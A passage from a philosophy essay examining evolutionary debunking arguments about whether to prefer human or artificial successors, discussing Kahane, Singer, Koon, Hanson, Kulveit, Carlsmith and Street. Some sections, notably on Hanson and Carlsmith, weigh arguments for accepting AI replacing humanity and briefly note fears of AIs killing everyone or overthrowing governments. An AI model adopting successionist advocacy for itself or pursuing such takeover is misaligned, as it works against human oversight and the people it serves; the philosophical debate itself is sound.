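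Bramble admits that hatred of pain and pain's link with injury might have evolved together, which would debunk the belief. He doubts this because any feeling could then have served as the alarm for injury, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But we would also expect an effective alarm to feel that way, and Bramble has no evidence about the first animals that felt pain. His theory, if correct, would give Boris what he needs, because a similar account of kin is much harder to defend. Sea urchins do nothing for their young, so animals in general probably did not love their offspring before there was any advantage in it.

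Boris might instead say that he can feel how bad pain is, while Anna can't feel the importance of descent in the same way. Kahane replies that we are directly aware of being in pain and of what it is like, but that evolution could still have produced our belief that it is bad. If badness is an objective reason to avoid something, it is unclear what it would mean to observe it by introspection.

### Insight through reason

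De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe that reason can discover moral truths, so they could say that evolution led us to think pain is bad and that reason independently confirms it. But many people say that reason confirms partiality too. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that those people are mistaking an evolved feeling for reason, Kahane can ask how they know they aren't making the same mistake about pain. And if they could show by reasoning alone that partiality is mistaken, they would not need the evolutionary argument.

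Roger Crisp (2025) agrees that one can also claim that partiality toward kin is self-evident. He cites Sidgwick, who denied that anyone could simply see that parents have greater duties to their own children than to other people "whose happiness equally depends on our exertions". Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree with Sidgwick. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that a strong feeling that we owe our children more is not enough to justify the belief. Crisp accepts this but points out that a strong feeling is not enough to justify belief in universal benevolence either.

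He also notes that the usefulness of arithmetic gives us no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had already answered this comparison in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016). They argued that selection favored getting sums right because an ancestor who miscounted would have been worse off, whereas a false moral belief could be as useful as a true one. This is a good reason to treat arithmetic differently from ethics, but it does not justify treating pain differently from partiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their argument against partial reasons persuasive but not decisive.

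Crisp has nevertheless moved closer to their view. He once held, much as Sidgwick did, that self-interest and the general good both give us reasons, but he now has doubts about self-interest. If two acts differ only in that one produces more happiness, he cannot see how it could be rational to choose the other and waste value for nothing. He then imagines choosing between an outcome in which he does better and an innocent stranger does worse, and the reverse. The only thing that favors the first outcome is that he is the one who benefits, and here he is more inclined to accept a debunking argument. He finds identity, meaning who someone is, "a less secure basis for rational judgement" than value. He would doubt the rationality of aliens who sacrificed value for no reason more than that of completely unselfish aliens.

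Crisp is writing about self-interest, but Anna also relies on identity if she favors human successors because they are *ours*. In the matched-successors case she gives up no value, because both futures are equally valuable. The better the artificial lives become, the more value she gives up for the sake of identity, and the more seriously she should take Crisp's doubt. The doubt applies less clearly if she thinks human descent makes a future better for everyone, since she would then be disagreeing with Boris about what is valuable. In any case, Crisp thinks philosophers should suspend judgment when they disagree with people who are as well placed to know as they are, so neither Anna nor Boris should be confident.

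### Third-factor replies

Some realists accept that selection did not respond to moral truth, but argue that our moral beliefs could still be reliable. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) says the problem is to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, we usually explain a match by saying that one set of facts causes the other or that one consists of the other. A realist like Enoch can't use either explanation. But two things can also match because of a third, as when two clocks that have no effect on each other agree because the same person set them both.

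Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value whatever helped them survive, so if survival is good, the things they valued tended to be good. Their beliefs about value would then be roughly right, and not by coincidence, even though goodness had no effect on selection. In Erik Wielenberg's version, the third factor is consciousness, roughly because a creature that can believe it has rights must have the kind of mind that gives it rights.

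In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. If the claim is true, evolution has led us to true beliefs about pain. If it is false, many of our beliefs about value are badly mistaken, but they would be mistaken whatever their origin. Skarsaune argues that evolution gives the realist nothing new to worry about in either case. Kahane points out that this does not show that pain is bad. To conclude that it is, we would have to be entitled to assume so when we answer the debunker. And if we may assume whatever we find most convincing, someone convinced of partiality may assume that too.

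### A third-factor reply for kin

We can construct a reply of this kind for parental partiality:

1. Human infants die unless someone looks after them.
2. If someone helpless depends on you, you have a special reason to look after them.
3. Selection favored parents who felt that they had a special reason to look after their children, because the children were helpless and carried their parents' genes.
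4. The children for whom our ancestors felt responsible were therefore mostly children who depended on them, so the feeling was mostly correct.

The second step is a moral assumption, like Enoch's assumption that survival is good. If we accept it, the reply shows that parents usually have special reasons to care for the children they are raising. It does not show that descent matters, because the reasons come from dependence, which usually went along with descent in the past but doesn't have to:

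| Who needs care | Descended from us? | Does the reply support special concern? |
|---|---|---|
| A baby we have adopted | No | Yes, because it depends on us |
| A sperm donor's child, thriving in another family | Yes | No, because it does not depend on the donor |
| An artificial child we are raising | No | Yes, if it is as helpless as a human child |
| Our descendants in 2500 | Yes | No more than for anyone else alive then who depends on us equally |

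Sidgwick's phrase about happiness that "equally depends on our exertions" fits the matched-successors case. Both populations inherit whatever earlier generations leave them, and both begin with children someone has to raise. If dependence is what matters, Anna has no more reason to favor one than the other.

Anna could change the second step to say that we have a special reason to care for anyone descended from us. Her reply would then vindicate descent directly, but only by assuming what Boris denies. Boris can't object to this kind of assumption if he relies on Skarsaune, who assumes that pain is bad in order to show that our beliefs about pain are true. But he can say that hardly anyone doubts that pain is bad, while he and Anna disagree about whether descent matters.

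Another weakness of Anna's version is that, even if descent matters, a third-factor reply explains at most why she is right about her children. Selection could favor correct feelings about children because those feelings affected which children survived. It could not favor correct beliefs about people five centuries away, since nobody could direct help only to their own descendants that far ahead. Anna would need some other reason to think she is also right about the year 2500.

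### Hallucinated geese

Koon (2021) argues in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that all third-factor replies beg the question. Koon relies on calibrationism, the view that evidence about how reliable you are should affect how much you trust your judgment. In one example, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because he can see that the geese are really there.

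This reasoning is bad even if the geese are real. Koon concludes that when we have evidence that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, we must set aside the beliefs it produces while we decide whether to trust it. Calibrationists call this the independence requirement. Enoch's assumption that survival is good seems plausible only because our moral intuitions support it, and the debunker has called the reliability of those intuitions into question.

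Koon also imagines an alien species whose members feel morally obliged to stay out of certain forests. Visitors from Earth discover that the ground there once contained radioactive thorium, which would have caused mutations in the aliens' eggs and sperm. Selection therefore gave the aliens an aversion to those places. One of their philosophers could reply that land that once held thorium really is forbidden, so evolution led the species to the right beliefs. This reply has the same form as Enoch's, and it would convince nobody who didn't already share the aversion.

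Defenders of third-factor replies say we can't show that our eyesight is reliable without trusting our senses either. But Koon does not require us to prove that a faculty is reliable before we use it. The independence requirement applies only when we have independent evidence against a faculty, and we have none against sight, which selection favored because accurate vision is useful.

The philosopher Katia Vavova asks how we could know that our moral beliefs are likely to be wrong if we can't assume anything about what morality is like. Koon answers with the example of a clicking box that supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields". Even if you have no idea what such fields are, you should stop trusting the box as a detector once you learn that its manufacturer built it as a metronome, because something made for one purpose rarely happens to be good at another.

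Koon admits that the independence requirement is the least secure part of the argument. Thomas Kelly defends a rival view, on which we should weigh all our evidence together, including evidence from a suspect faculty. A strong enough moral conviction might then outweigh doubts about its origin. That would probably help Boris more than Anna, since most people are surer that agony is bad than that descent matters.

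With the independence requirement, Koon's argument does not help Boris. Koon directs it at every moral belief, assuming that moral realism is true. One of Koon's examples is the belief that other people's lives and well-being matter, which selection may have favored because it helped our ancestors cooperate. If Boris must also set aside his moral intuitions, he has no basis for preferring less suffering.

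Boris could try a more limited argument, trusting most moral beliefs and doubting only those about kin. We discount the opinion of the doting mother in this way. She would admire her son whatever he did, and we can see that she isn't applying the ordinary standards of good conduct that we trust. Boris could likewise start from a belief he shares with Anna, such as that nobody matters less because of their race or caste, and argue that ancestry shouldn't matter either. That might be a good argument, but it is a moral one, and evolution would only help explain why Anna had not already accepted its conclusion.

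### Giving up realism

Koon hopes that readers will abandon moral realism instead of their moral beliefs. If the badness of pain depends on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that creatures who evolved to hate pain are right to call it bad. But partiality then escapes debunking as well, because evolution gave us partial attitudes too. Kahane thinks universal benevolence would be very hard to defend on such a view, since few people's attitudes are impartial. Utilitarians like Singer want to keep both universal benevolence and the badness of pain, but Kahane suggests that realism allows only the first and anti-realism only the second.

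Jaquet proposes a compromise in which moral truths are independent of our attitudes but truths about well-being depend on them. Pain is bad for us because we dislike it. Evolution gave us the dislike, and we know what we dislike, so our belief that pain is bad for us is true. There are reasons to accept this compromise apart from its usefulness against Kahane. It is odd to say that something is good for a person if she would not care about it even when she was rational and fully informed. Moral truths don't seem to depend on attitudes in this way, since we can know that what Charles Manson did was wrong without knowing whether he enjoyed his life as a killer.

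This may be the best answer to Kahane, because it protects the belief that pain is bad without protecting partiality. It still requires that we can know by reason that universal benevolence is true. It could also be a problem for Boris. On one version, a person's good is getting what she wants, so if many people want their biological descendants to inherit the future, an impartial utilitarian may have to count that desire along with everyone else's.

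### Reflection and its starting points

Many realists would say it hardly matters how our moral beliefs started, because we have been thinking about them ever since. William FitzPatrick, for instance, argues that we condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls because we can see that it is cruel and unjust, which is what makes it wrong. Selection gave us minds capable of such thinking but did not determine the conclusions.

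McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that we cannot think about whether an act is wrong without some prior sense of what makes acts wrong, and that evolution has shaped that sense. McKay compares us to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. However carefully he thinks about the data, his conclusions will be no better than the data unless he can draw on knowledge from another source. McKay thinks we have no such source in ethics.

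The comparison may be too pessimistic. A scientist can sometimes find errors because the readings contradict each other, and reflection can reveal similar contradictions among our moral intuitions. But reflection may not show which intuition to give up. If people became less partial after long reflection, as Hopster suggests they might, they might have corrected a bias, or one evolved intuition might have overridden another.

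Russ Shafer-Landau suggests starting instead from moral beliefs that have no reproductive advantage, such as the belief that all people are equally valuable. This resembles de Lazari-Radek and Singer's defense of universal benevolence. McKay objects that we would then need another explanation of how we came to have such beliefs. Our eyes and our basic grasp of numbers are reliable because selection eliminated less accurate versions. If no similar process corrected a moral intuition, that is a reason to trust it less. Cultures also select among beliefs, but a belief can spread because it makes a society rich or its armies strong, whether or not it is true.

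McKay accepts that reasoning is reliable and that it can lead us to abstract mathematics that was no use to our ancestors. But mathematics, unlike ethics, starts from simple judgments that our ancestors benefited from getting right. To defend universal benevolence, de Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to show that reasoning can lead to it without starting from moral feeling.

### Where impartial concern comes from

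Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers an explanation for belief in universal benevolence that does not assume the principle is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had argued that great thinkers in separate traditions independently reached something like it, in the form of the Golden Rule. Cofnas suggests that moral teachers in many places simply noticed that people behave better when they imagine themselves in someone else's position. People already had the capacity for empathy, and any teacher who wanted a peaceful community had a reason to appeal to it.

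Cofnas also denies that the traditions agree on anything as demanding as universal benevolence. In Leviticus, the command to love your neighbor as yourself refers to "the sons of your people", and most rabbinic commentators took the neighbor to be a fellow Jew. The Confucian philosopher Mencius called his rival Mozi a beast for teaching that we should care for everyone alike. In a survey Cofnas cites, fewer than a quarter of philosophers today are consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. If universal benevolence appeals mainly to thinkers from one tradition, there is much less agreement to explain.

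Cofnas admits that his explanation is speculative, but says the same of the standard evolutionary explanations of partiality. Kin selection might give me an urge to favor my own relatives, but it doesn't obviously follow that I would come to believe that everyone should favor theirs, as Anna does if she thinks that a Martian should favor Martians. If speculative explanations can debunk a belief, they threaten universal benevolence as well as partiality. Cofnas thinks they can, because we shouldn't believe in objective moral facts when we can explain moral beliefs without them. Levy and Levy set a higher standard for debunking, and on their view both beliefs would so far survive.

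Singer and de Lazari-Radek argue that universal benevolence is still less likely to have an off-track explanation, because helping strangers who will never return the favor seldom spreads your genes. But Anna's concern for the species doesn't spread her genes either, and both attitudes may have begun as feelings about the people around us that later extended to people we will never meet.

The two feelings might have spread for different reasons. Perhaps sympathy extends to strangers when we realize that their pain is no different from our friends' pain, whereas kin feeling extends to the species through a loose analogy with the family. That would favor universal benevolence. But Anna could answer that a friend's pain does differ from a stranger's, because it is her friend's. Partialists and impartialists already disagree about whether that difference matters.

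### Explaining why people become successionists

Opponents of successionism have debunking explanations too. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that the view spreads because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass them, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Accepting successionism resolves all this, because they can then see the replacement of humanity as something to be proud of.

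According to Kulveit, successionism draws on ideas already in circulation, including contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the idea that AIs are our children, and the belief that progress is inevitable. An idea that combines these into a comforting story can spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit says his essay will not examine whether successionist claims are true, though he also calls them false and dangerous. In an appendix he adds some counterarguments, including that most humans want their children to inherit the future. That argument does not depend on descent being morally important, because it is enough that people want human successors and that nobody has the right to overrule them.

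One commenter complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about "AI safety". Such an essay might argue that people who fear AI also like to see themselves as heroes saving the world. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about ideas of AI doom and had made notes on them. Another commenter doubted that successionists feel any dissonance, since many of them assume that technology is good and never seriously consider the danger.

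Kulveit offers no data on this. If his theory is right, dissonance should be strongest among those closest to the development of advanced AI, so successionism should be more common among them than among equally well-informed outsiders. But we could see the same pattern if people who already liked the idea of artificial successors were more likely to go into AI. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to know what people believed before they entered the field.

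Suppose Kulveit is right, and 30% of AI developers would become successionists whether or not the view was true. Then their belief is no evidence for or against the view, just as Anna's intuition is no evidence if she was bound to have it. We would still have to consider any arguments they give.

Explaining an opponent's belief can settle a disagreement when it gives us a reason to distrust only one side. If Alex sees geese in a field after drinking drugged coffee, and a passenger who drank none sees an empty field, we should believe the passenger. But if the passenger drank the same coffee, and the drug makes some people see geese and others overlook them, we can't trust either of them about the field. They would have to stop the car and check some other way.

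Anna and Boris are closer to the second situation. Evolution plausibly influenced both her concern for kin and his concern about suffering, and each can suggest motives for the other's view of AI. Like Kahane's cult members, they would be mistaken to conclude that the two explanations cancel out and that both can trust their intuitions again. Boris could do better by showing that a defense such as Jaquet's protects his belief about suffering but not her belief about descent. Anna could do better by giving a reason to care about descent that doesn't rely on its seeming important to her.

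## Hanson's argument that evolved instincts should favor AI descendants

The economist Robin Hanson does not ask Anna to stop favoring her descendants. He argues that AIs will be her descendants too, so her evolved instincts should lead her to favor them. He made the case in 2023 in an essay for the online magazine Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. Boris could use this argument without first persuading Anna that descent is unimportant. It goes roughly like this:

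1. Natural selection favors creatures that are wary of rivals living alongside them, however similar, and indulgent toward their descendants, however strange.
2. A creature's descendants are whatever inherits its "genes", meaning whatever parts of it code for behavior. In humans these are now mostly cultural.
3. Future AIs will inherit our "genes", because we are giving AIs tendencies to value such things as laughter, friendship, markets and law, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build.
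4. Future AIs are therefore our descendants. They are not our rivals, since they don't exist yet.
5. An instinct to fight them is therefore "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson compares hostility to AI with a proposal to stop anyone from leaving Earth because people in space will one day outnumber those on Earth and might attack them. If there were already people in space, it could make sense to take Earth's side. But until someone leaves, people in space are only one kind of descendant we might have, and evolution gives us no general reason to oppose them.

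Critics told Hanson that AIs are only metaphorically descendants. He answers in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means it literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, as he understands it, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to cause more things like itself. DNA is one way this happens. Hanson accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, they are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop moving. A computer virus that can change as it copies itself is a better descendant. A novel can be one too, if it leads other authors to write similar novels.

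Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to reproduce and spread. He expects advanced AIs to do very well by these criteria.

### An evolutionary mistake and a moral one

A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is making a mistake by a reproductive standard. Selection favored warblers that fed whatever was in the nest, because it was usually their own young. Hanson accuses people who fear AI of the opposite mistake, treating their own descendants as intruders.

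The debunker makes a different charge against Anna, that her belief doesn't respond to moral truth. A mother who feeds her own children makes no evolutionary mistake, but a debunker could still make this charge against her belief that they matter more. Conversely, suppose Hanson is right about evolution, but Anna has a sound moral argument that only biological descent matters. Her hostility to artificial successors would then be an evolutionary mistake, but her belief would be justified.

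Boris also can't simply combine the two charges. Hanson relies on the instinct to favor descendants and wants Anna to extend it to AIs, but the debunker tells her that this instinct is no evidence that descendants matter more. If she accepts that, she loses Hanson's reason for welcoming AIs as well as her own reason for preferring humans.

He could instead present them as alternatives. Either what selection favors tells us whom to care about, and we should care about AIs, or it doesn't, and Anna's preference for human successors loses its support. Anna can resist the first alternative by denying that selection favors indulging AIs, and the second by looking for reasons to prefer humans that have nothing to do with selection.

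### Whether selection favors caring for beings without our DNA

Hamilton's rule does not favor sacrifices for a being that carries none of our DNA, unless they somehow benefit our relatives. Adoption shows why raising more children is not enough to spread a gene variant. Imagine a population of 1,000 in which each person would normally raise two children, who for simplicity inherit only that person's gene variants. A hundred people have a variant that makes them raise one child of their own and adopt two randomly chosen orphans who would otherwise have died. Each adopter raises three children instead of two, and so has more "descendants" in Hanson's wide sense. But only one in ten of the orphans carries the variant, the same proportion as in the whole population. The next generation has 2,100 people, of whom 120 carry the variant, so its share falls from 10% to 5.7%.

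Now suppose that adopting is a custom that children learn from whoever raises them. All 300 children in the adopters' homes grow up to be adopters, so the share of adopters rises from 10% to about 14%, whereas it would fall if people inherited the behavior through DNA.

Hanson could reply that human evolution is now mostly cultural. In Quillette he says that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least ten thousand years, and in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he says that cultural evolution has dominated for many hundreds of thousands of years. But his complaint is about instincts, which we presumably inherit in large part through DNA. An instinct that evolved because it spread DNA is not malfunctioning when it makes us wary of beings that would replace everyone who has DNA.

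The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) makes this objection by distinguishing genes from memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another). Machines will probably inherit our memes but not our DNA, unless we go to considerable trouble to preserve it. The post says that Hanson's definition of "genes" conflates the two, and that we can't speak of descendants without saying which line of inheritance we mean. On this view, hostility to AI reflects competition between two lines of inheritance that exist in the same people, so it isn't a mistake. The post adds that, by Hanson's definition, the gut bacteria we excrete would be our descendants. That example is less damaging, since Hanson already accepts pebbles as descendants and could rank bacteria just as low.

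A separate post on the same blog, *The demographic transition revisited*, attributes low birth rates to memes. When people learned mostly from their families, an idea that left its followers childless soon died out because they had no children to teach it to. Now that people learn mostly from others outside the family, such an idea can keep spreading. This is only one theory of why birth rates have fallen, but the same process occurs in the artificial history of the matched-successors case, where a custom of raising artificial children spreads until no biological children are born.

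Hanson warns against treating the spread of one habit as evolutionary success. In *On Evolved Values* he imagines that your actions are making the color purple more popular. If the other things that make you act that way are reproducing less than their rivals, you are losing in evolutionary terms, and purple will eventually decline too. Culture carried by AIs would be less vulnerable than a fashion for purple, because AIs could keep copying it after we were gone. But by this standard, our DNA would still have failed completely, even if machines kept our music going successfully.

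One problem with the fourth step of Hanson's argument is that human-level AIs will be future beings only until someone builds them, and then they will live alongside us. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, also from 2023, Hanson says that if culture changes fast enough, our descendants may overlap with us, hold different values and have more power, which would put us in conflict with them. Selection could well favor creatures that avoid producing their own most dangerous rivals. In the space analogy, Hanson also allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Anna may be in that position if future AIs take after their developers more than they take after her.

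### Descent by degrees

Calling AIs "descendants", as Hanson's definition does, might not make people care more about them. One reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that many people care about having biological human descendants because instinct and tradition have taught them to, and that neither has taught them to care about artificial ones. Another reader doubted that people care about descendants as such, and thought they care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what humans share, such as the capacity for humanlike experience.

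A novelist's book might count as her descendant in Hanson's sense, but he would agree that she should save her daughter from a fire before the manuscript, since the daughter inherits far more from her and novels depend on people to reproduce. But his criteria also count a descendant's chance of reproducing, so that, other things equal, a daughter who could have children would deserve more indulgence than her infertile sister. Most parents would find that repugnant. The criteria are therefore a poor account of parental love, even if they may be a fair guide to what spreads our "genes".

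McCluskey, in *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), accepts Hanson's broad sense of "genes" but objects that both Hanson and his opponents write as if AIs must be 100% or 0% our descendants. McCluskey cares about how much of his "genes", including culture, our AI successors carry. If developers give AIs whatever values are easiest to build in, he would not call those AIs our descendants. If the AIs take on the culture of influential people, he would approve somewhat, because people like him would be reproducing, but he would also worry somewhat that the AIs had too many of other people's values and too few of his. He expects at least some AIs to be humanlike enough to preserve part of what he values.

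Degrees of descent make sense, but nobody has a measure of cultural inheritance comparable to genetic relatedness (r), which is 1/4 for a grandchild. If a machine knows Anna's favorite poems and has no fear of death, people who agree on all the facts might still disagree about what fraction of her it inherits.

Anna can also appeal to degrees in the matched-successors case. Both populations inherit our languages, books and unsolved problems, but the human one also inherits our DNA. The two would do equal harm in this case, and we can stipulate that they need the same help and would spread equally far. By Hanson's own criteria, the extra inheritance then makes the human population slightly more worth indulging. To avoid this result, Hanson would have to say that DNA counts for nothing. He does call it a temporary way of encoding our behavior and bodies, but that gives us a reason to expect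 its disappearance without giving us a reason to be indifferent to it.

### What selection favors and what we have reason to do

Even if selection did favor indulging AIs, Anna could still ask why that should matter to her. Hanson writes that natural selection "just does not approve" of favoring our own generation over later ones, but selection is a process and can't approve of anything. Contraception often reduces reproductive fitness too, and few people regard that as a reason to stop using it.

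Hanson largely concedes this in *On Evolved Values*. He says you might not care much about winning the evolutionary game, as long as you accept that tendencies like yours will then make up a shrinking share of future behavior. That is a reason to reproduce only if you want your tendencies to last, as an altruist might. Hanson asks whether civilization is really better off if building a useful bridge means she leaves fewer successors who would build bridges. She has some reason to want successors, human or artificial, who inherit her altruism, but no reason to want AIs that lack it.

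We also don't know how long AIs would keep what we gave them. Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, and applies it to both biological and artificial descendants. Such beings might keep laughter and friendship only as long as these helped them reproduce. The first AIs might then qualify as our descendants because of features that later ones had lost. Hanson sees no way to prevent this except a strong government of the whole civilization that stops evolution or slows it to a crawl, and he thinks that would not be worth the resulting stagnation.

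Hanson has kept his conclusion about AI but shifted his emphasis. He posted *Don't Other AIs* on September 25, 2026 (Hanson, 2026), and the title of his October 16 post, *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, suggests that he still treats evolution as a guide to how we should live. Much of his writing that autumn concerned cultural drift, in which a culture changes without enough selection to weed out harmful changes. In an interview with Dan Faggella, the organizer of the "Worthy Successor" symposium, Hanson warned that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilizations robust. According to the notes to Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson predicts that without a radical change of course, our world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive successor.

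This worry is in tension with the idea that AIs are worthy descendants because they inherit our culture. If our culture is becoming less able to survive, AIs may be inheriting its weaknesses. *The demographic transition revisited* quotes Hanson calling low fertility the clearest proof of "biologically maladaptive" cultural drift. But if cultural descendants count as fully as biological ones, a generation that has few children and builds many AIs has not obviously failed to reproduce. Hanson could reply that low fertility is still dangerous until machines can carry on our culture without us.

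### Carlsmith on fear of AI as in-group partiality

Hanson also makes a complaint that doesn't depend on the word "descendant". He says that people who fear AI are "othering" it, that is, treating it as an enemy because it is different. In an earlier essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he attributed this partly to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly to fear of change. In an essay on this complaint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it in three steps:

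1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they think AIs are likelier to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. The greater fear of AIs is therefore a kind of arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

The second step needs the most defense. Hanson argues that AIs will be more like us than people fear, because developers will design them to fill roles that humans now fill, and because laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. He also argues that future humans will differ from us more than people assume. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he claims that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase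 more than fiftyfold within a century or so. Our biological descendants would then soon be "unaligned" too, meaning that their values would differ greatly from ours.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will fit into the human economy to the claim that they will have humanlike values. Hanson also assumes that laws will keep protecting humans when AIs hold most of the hard power. Fearing a neighbor who likes murder is not prejudice, even if he is also different from you. And many of the people Hanson criticizes don't care what a mind is made of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but he would care about the welfare of sentient machines.

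In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a conversation that involves the same disagreement about values. Hanson asks a woman named Katja for an example of a change in values that worries her, and she suggests AIs that just want to make a profit. Hanson answers that people already want to make a profit. But most people also want other things, and a world whose inhabitants wanted only profit would be very different from ours. Katja also says she would accept a change in her tastes, such as whether she enjoys broccoli, but not the loss of her desire to eat food she enjoys.

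Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim about future humans. He argues that if, even without AI, our descendants' values would drift until we would find their world worthless, however well we understood it, then anyone who wants the future to be good would have a reason to influence those humans' values too. That would not be a reason to worry less about AI. Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad that nobody had replaced them with someone else, and that even beings whose only aim was to maximize suffering would be glad we hadn't prevented them from existing.

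It matters more whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would have been glad to leave our values alone. If we could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values, so he can't rely on this answer. He seems to ask us to accept a future that would horrify us even after we had thought it through. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling what later generations value, and thinks people who work on AI should take that discomfort seriously.

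None of this helps Anna in the matched-successors case, where neither population is violent and both are equally wise. The second step of the reconstruction is then true by stipulation, and she still has to explain why her preference is not arbitrary. Hanson's evolutionary argument can't show that her preference is arbitrary, since selection has favored plenty of partiality toward kin and groups. His argument is itself partial, because he asks us to indulge AIs because they are *ours*. It would give us no reason to welcome equally happy and wise machines from another star that had inherited nothing from us.

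## Endorsing a preference one knows to be evolved

Debunking arguments apply to beliefs, so if Anna's preference involves no claim to truth, she could accept everything the debunker says about its origin and still keep it. People usually keep eating dessert after learning that a taste for sugar helped their ancestors survive.

But most people who care about humanity's future think they have reasons to care and could be wrong about what those reasons are. A mere taste doesn't seem to provide such reasons or leave room for that kind of mistake. Street and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offer different accounts of how an evolved attitude can still give us reasons.

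### Street's constructivism

Street's alternative to moral realism is constructivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on their own values. A consideration is a reason for someone to do something if they would still judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium. They would reach reflective equilibrium by testing all their value judgments against one another and against the facts until the judgments fit together.

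Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the theory with Street's example of a simple creature that values only its own survival and finds a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. The creature has a reason not to eat the plant, because eating it would defeat the one thing it values. A second creature, which values only its own death, has a reason to eat the same plant. On this theory, the second creature isn't wrong to value death, because no standard outside its own values could make it wrong.

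A person has many values, so one of them can turn out to be mistaken in light of the others. Street gives the example of a man who thinks he should treat people worse if they belong to some "out-group". He is mistaken if that judgment would not survive in reflective equilibrium.

Street tries to derive the rules for this scrutiny from what it is to value something. Suppose Joe says he absolutely must be home by midnight. He knows the last train is the only way to get there, but he sees no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that Joe doesn't really judge that he must get home, much as someone without children isn't a parent.

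This theory is compatible with any scientific explanation of our values, because it holds that what we have reason to do depends on our attitudes, "however we originally came to have them". Street thinks nothing was valuable before life began. Creatures then began to value things, and those that valued certain things tended to survive. Natural selection gave Anna many of her starting values, but her reasons depend on which of them withstand scrutiny.

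Other constructivists think scrutiny would lead everyone to the same moral conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists hold that moral obligations come from our nature as rational agents and so bind all rational beings. If they are right, Anna and Boris share some duties regardless of what they want, and those duties could limit what Anna may do to secure human successors. Street expects no such agreement, because she thinks someone who started life with radically different values would have radically different reasons.

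Values can also conflict within one person. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street would give priority to whichever judgment is more deeply Beth's, meaning more strongly held and more central to her other values. Anna may face a similar conflict if she wants both human successors and for future minds to flourish. She can have both in the matched-successors case, but if the artificial lives would be far better, she has to work out which concern is more deeply hers.

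The handout's objection is that this way of settling conflicts relies on a judgment about what people ought to do, which doesn't follow from the nature of valuing. Greif agrees. If Joe cares more about his health than about smoking but smokes anyway, he may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing. Constructivism therefore seems to need at least one principle that Street can't derive from the nature of valuing.

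Anna can't simply cite evolution as proof of constructivism either. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) argues that even if evolution has deeply influenced our moral judgments, this for the most part tells us nothing about what ultimately makes them true. If realism is correct and Anna believes that descent matters independently of what anyone thinks, her belief is just as open to debunking as before.

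### Frankfurt on love

In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt (2009) discusses a man who can save only one of two drowning people, a stranger and his wife. Bernard Williams had said that if the man looks for a general principle that permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt agrees but thinks that the marriage is beside the point. The wife might have tried several times to murder her husband, or they might have married for convenience and not met for thirty years. But if he loves her, he already has a reason to save her, because part of loving someone is treating their interests as reasons to act.

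Frankfurt denies that love has to be a response to the worth of what we love. He loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing about their characters, and he doesn't think they are better than other children. They are precious to him because he loves them. He adds that natural selection presumably explains why parents generally love their children. He can accept this explanation without difficulty, because his love never rested on a judgment about the children's merits that an evolutionary explanation could undermine.

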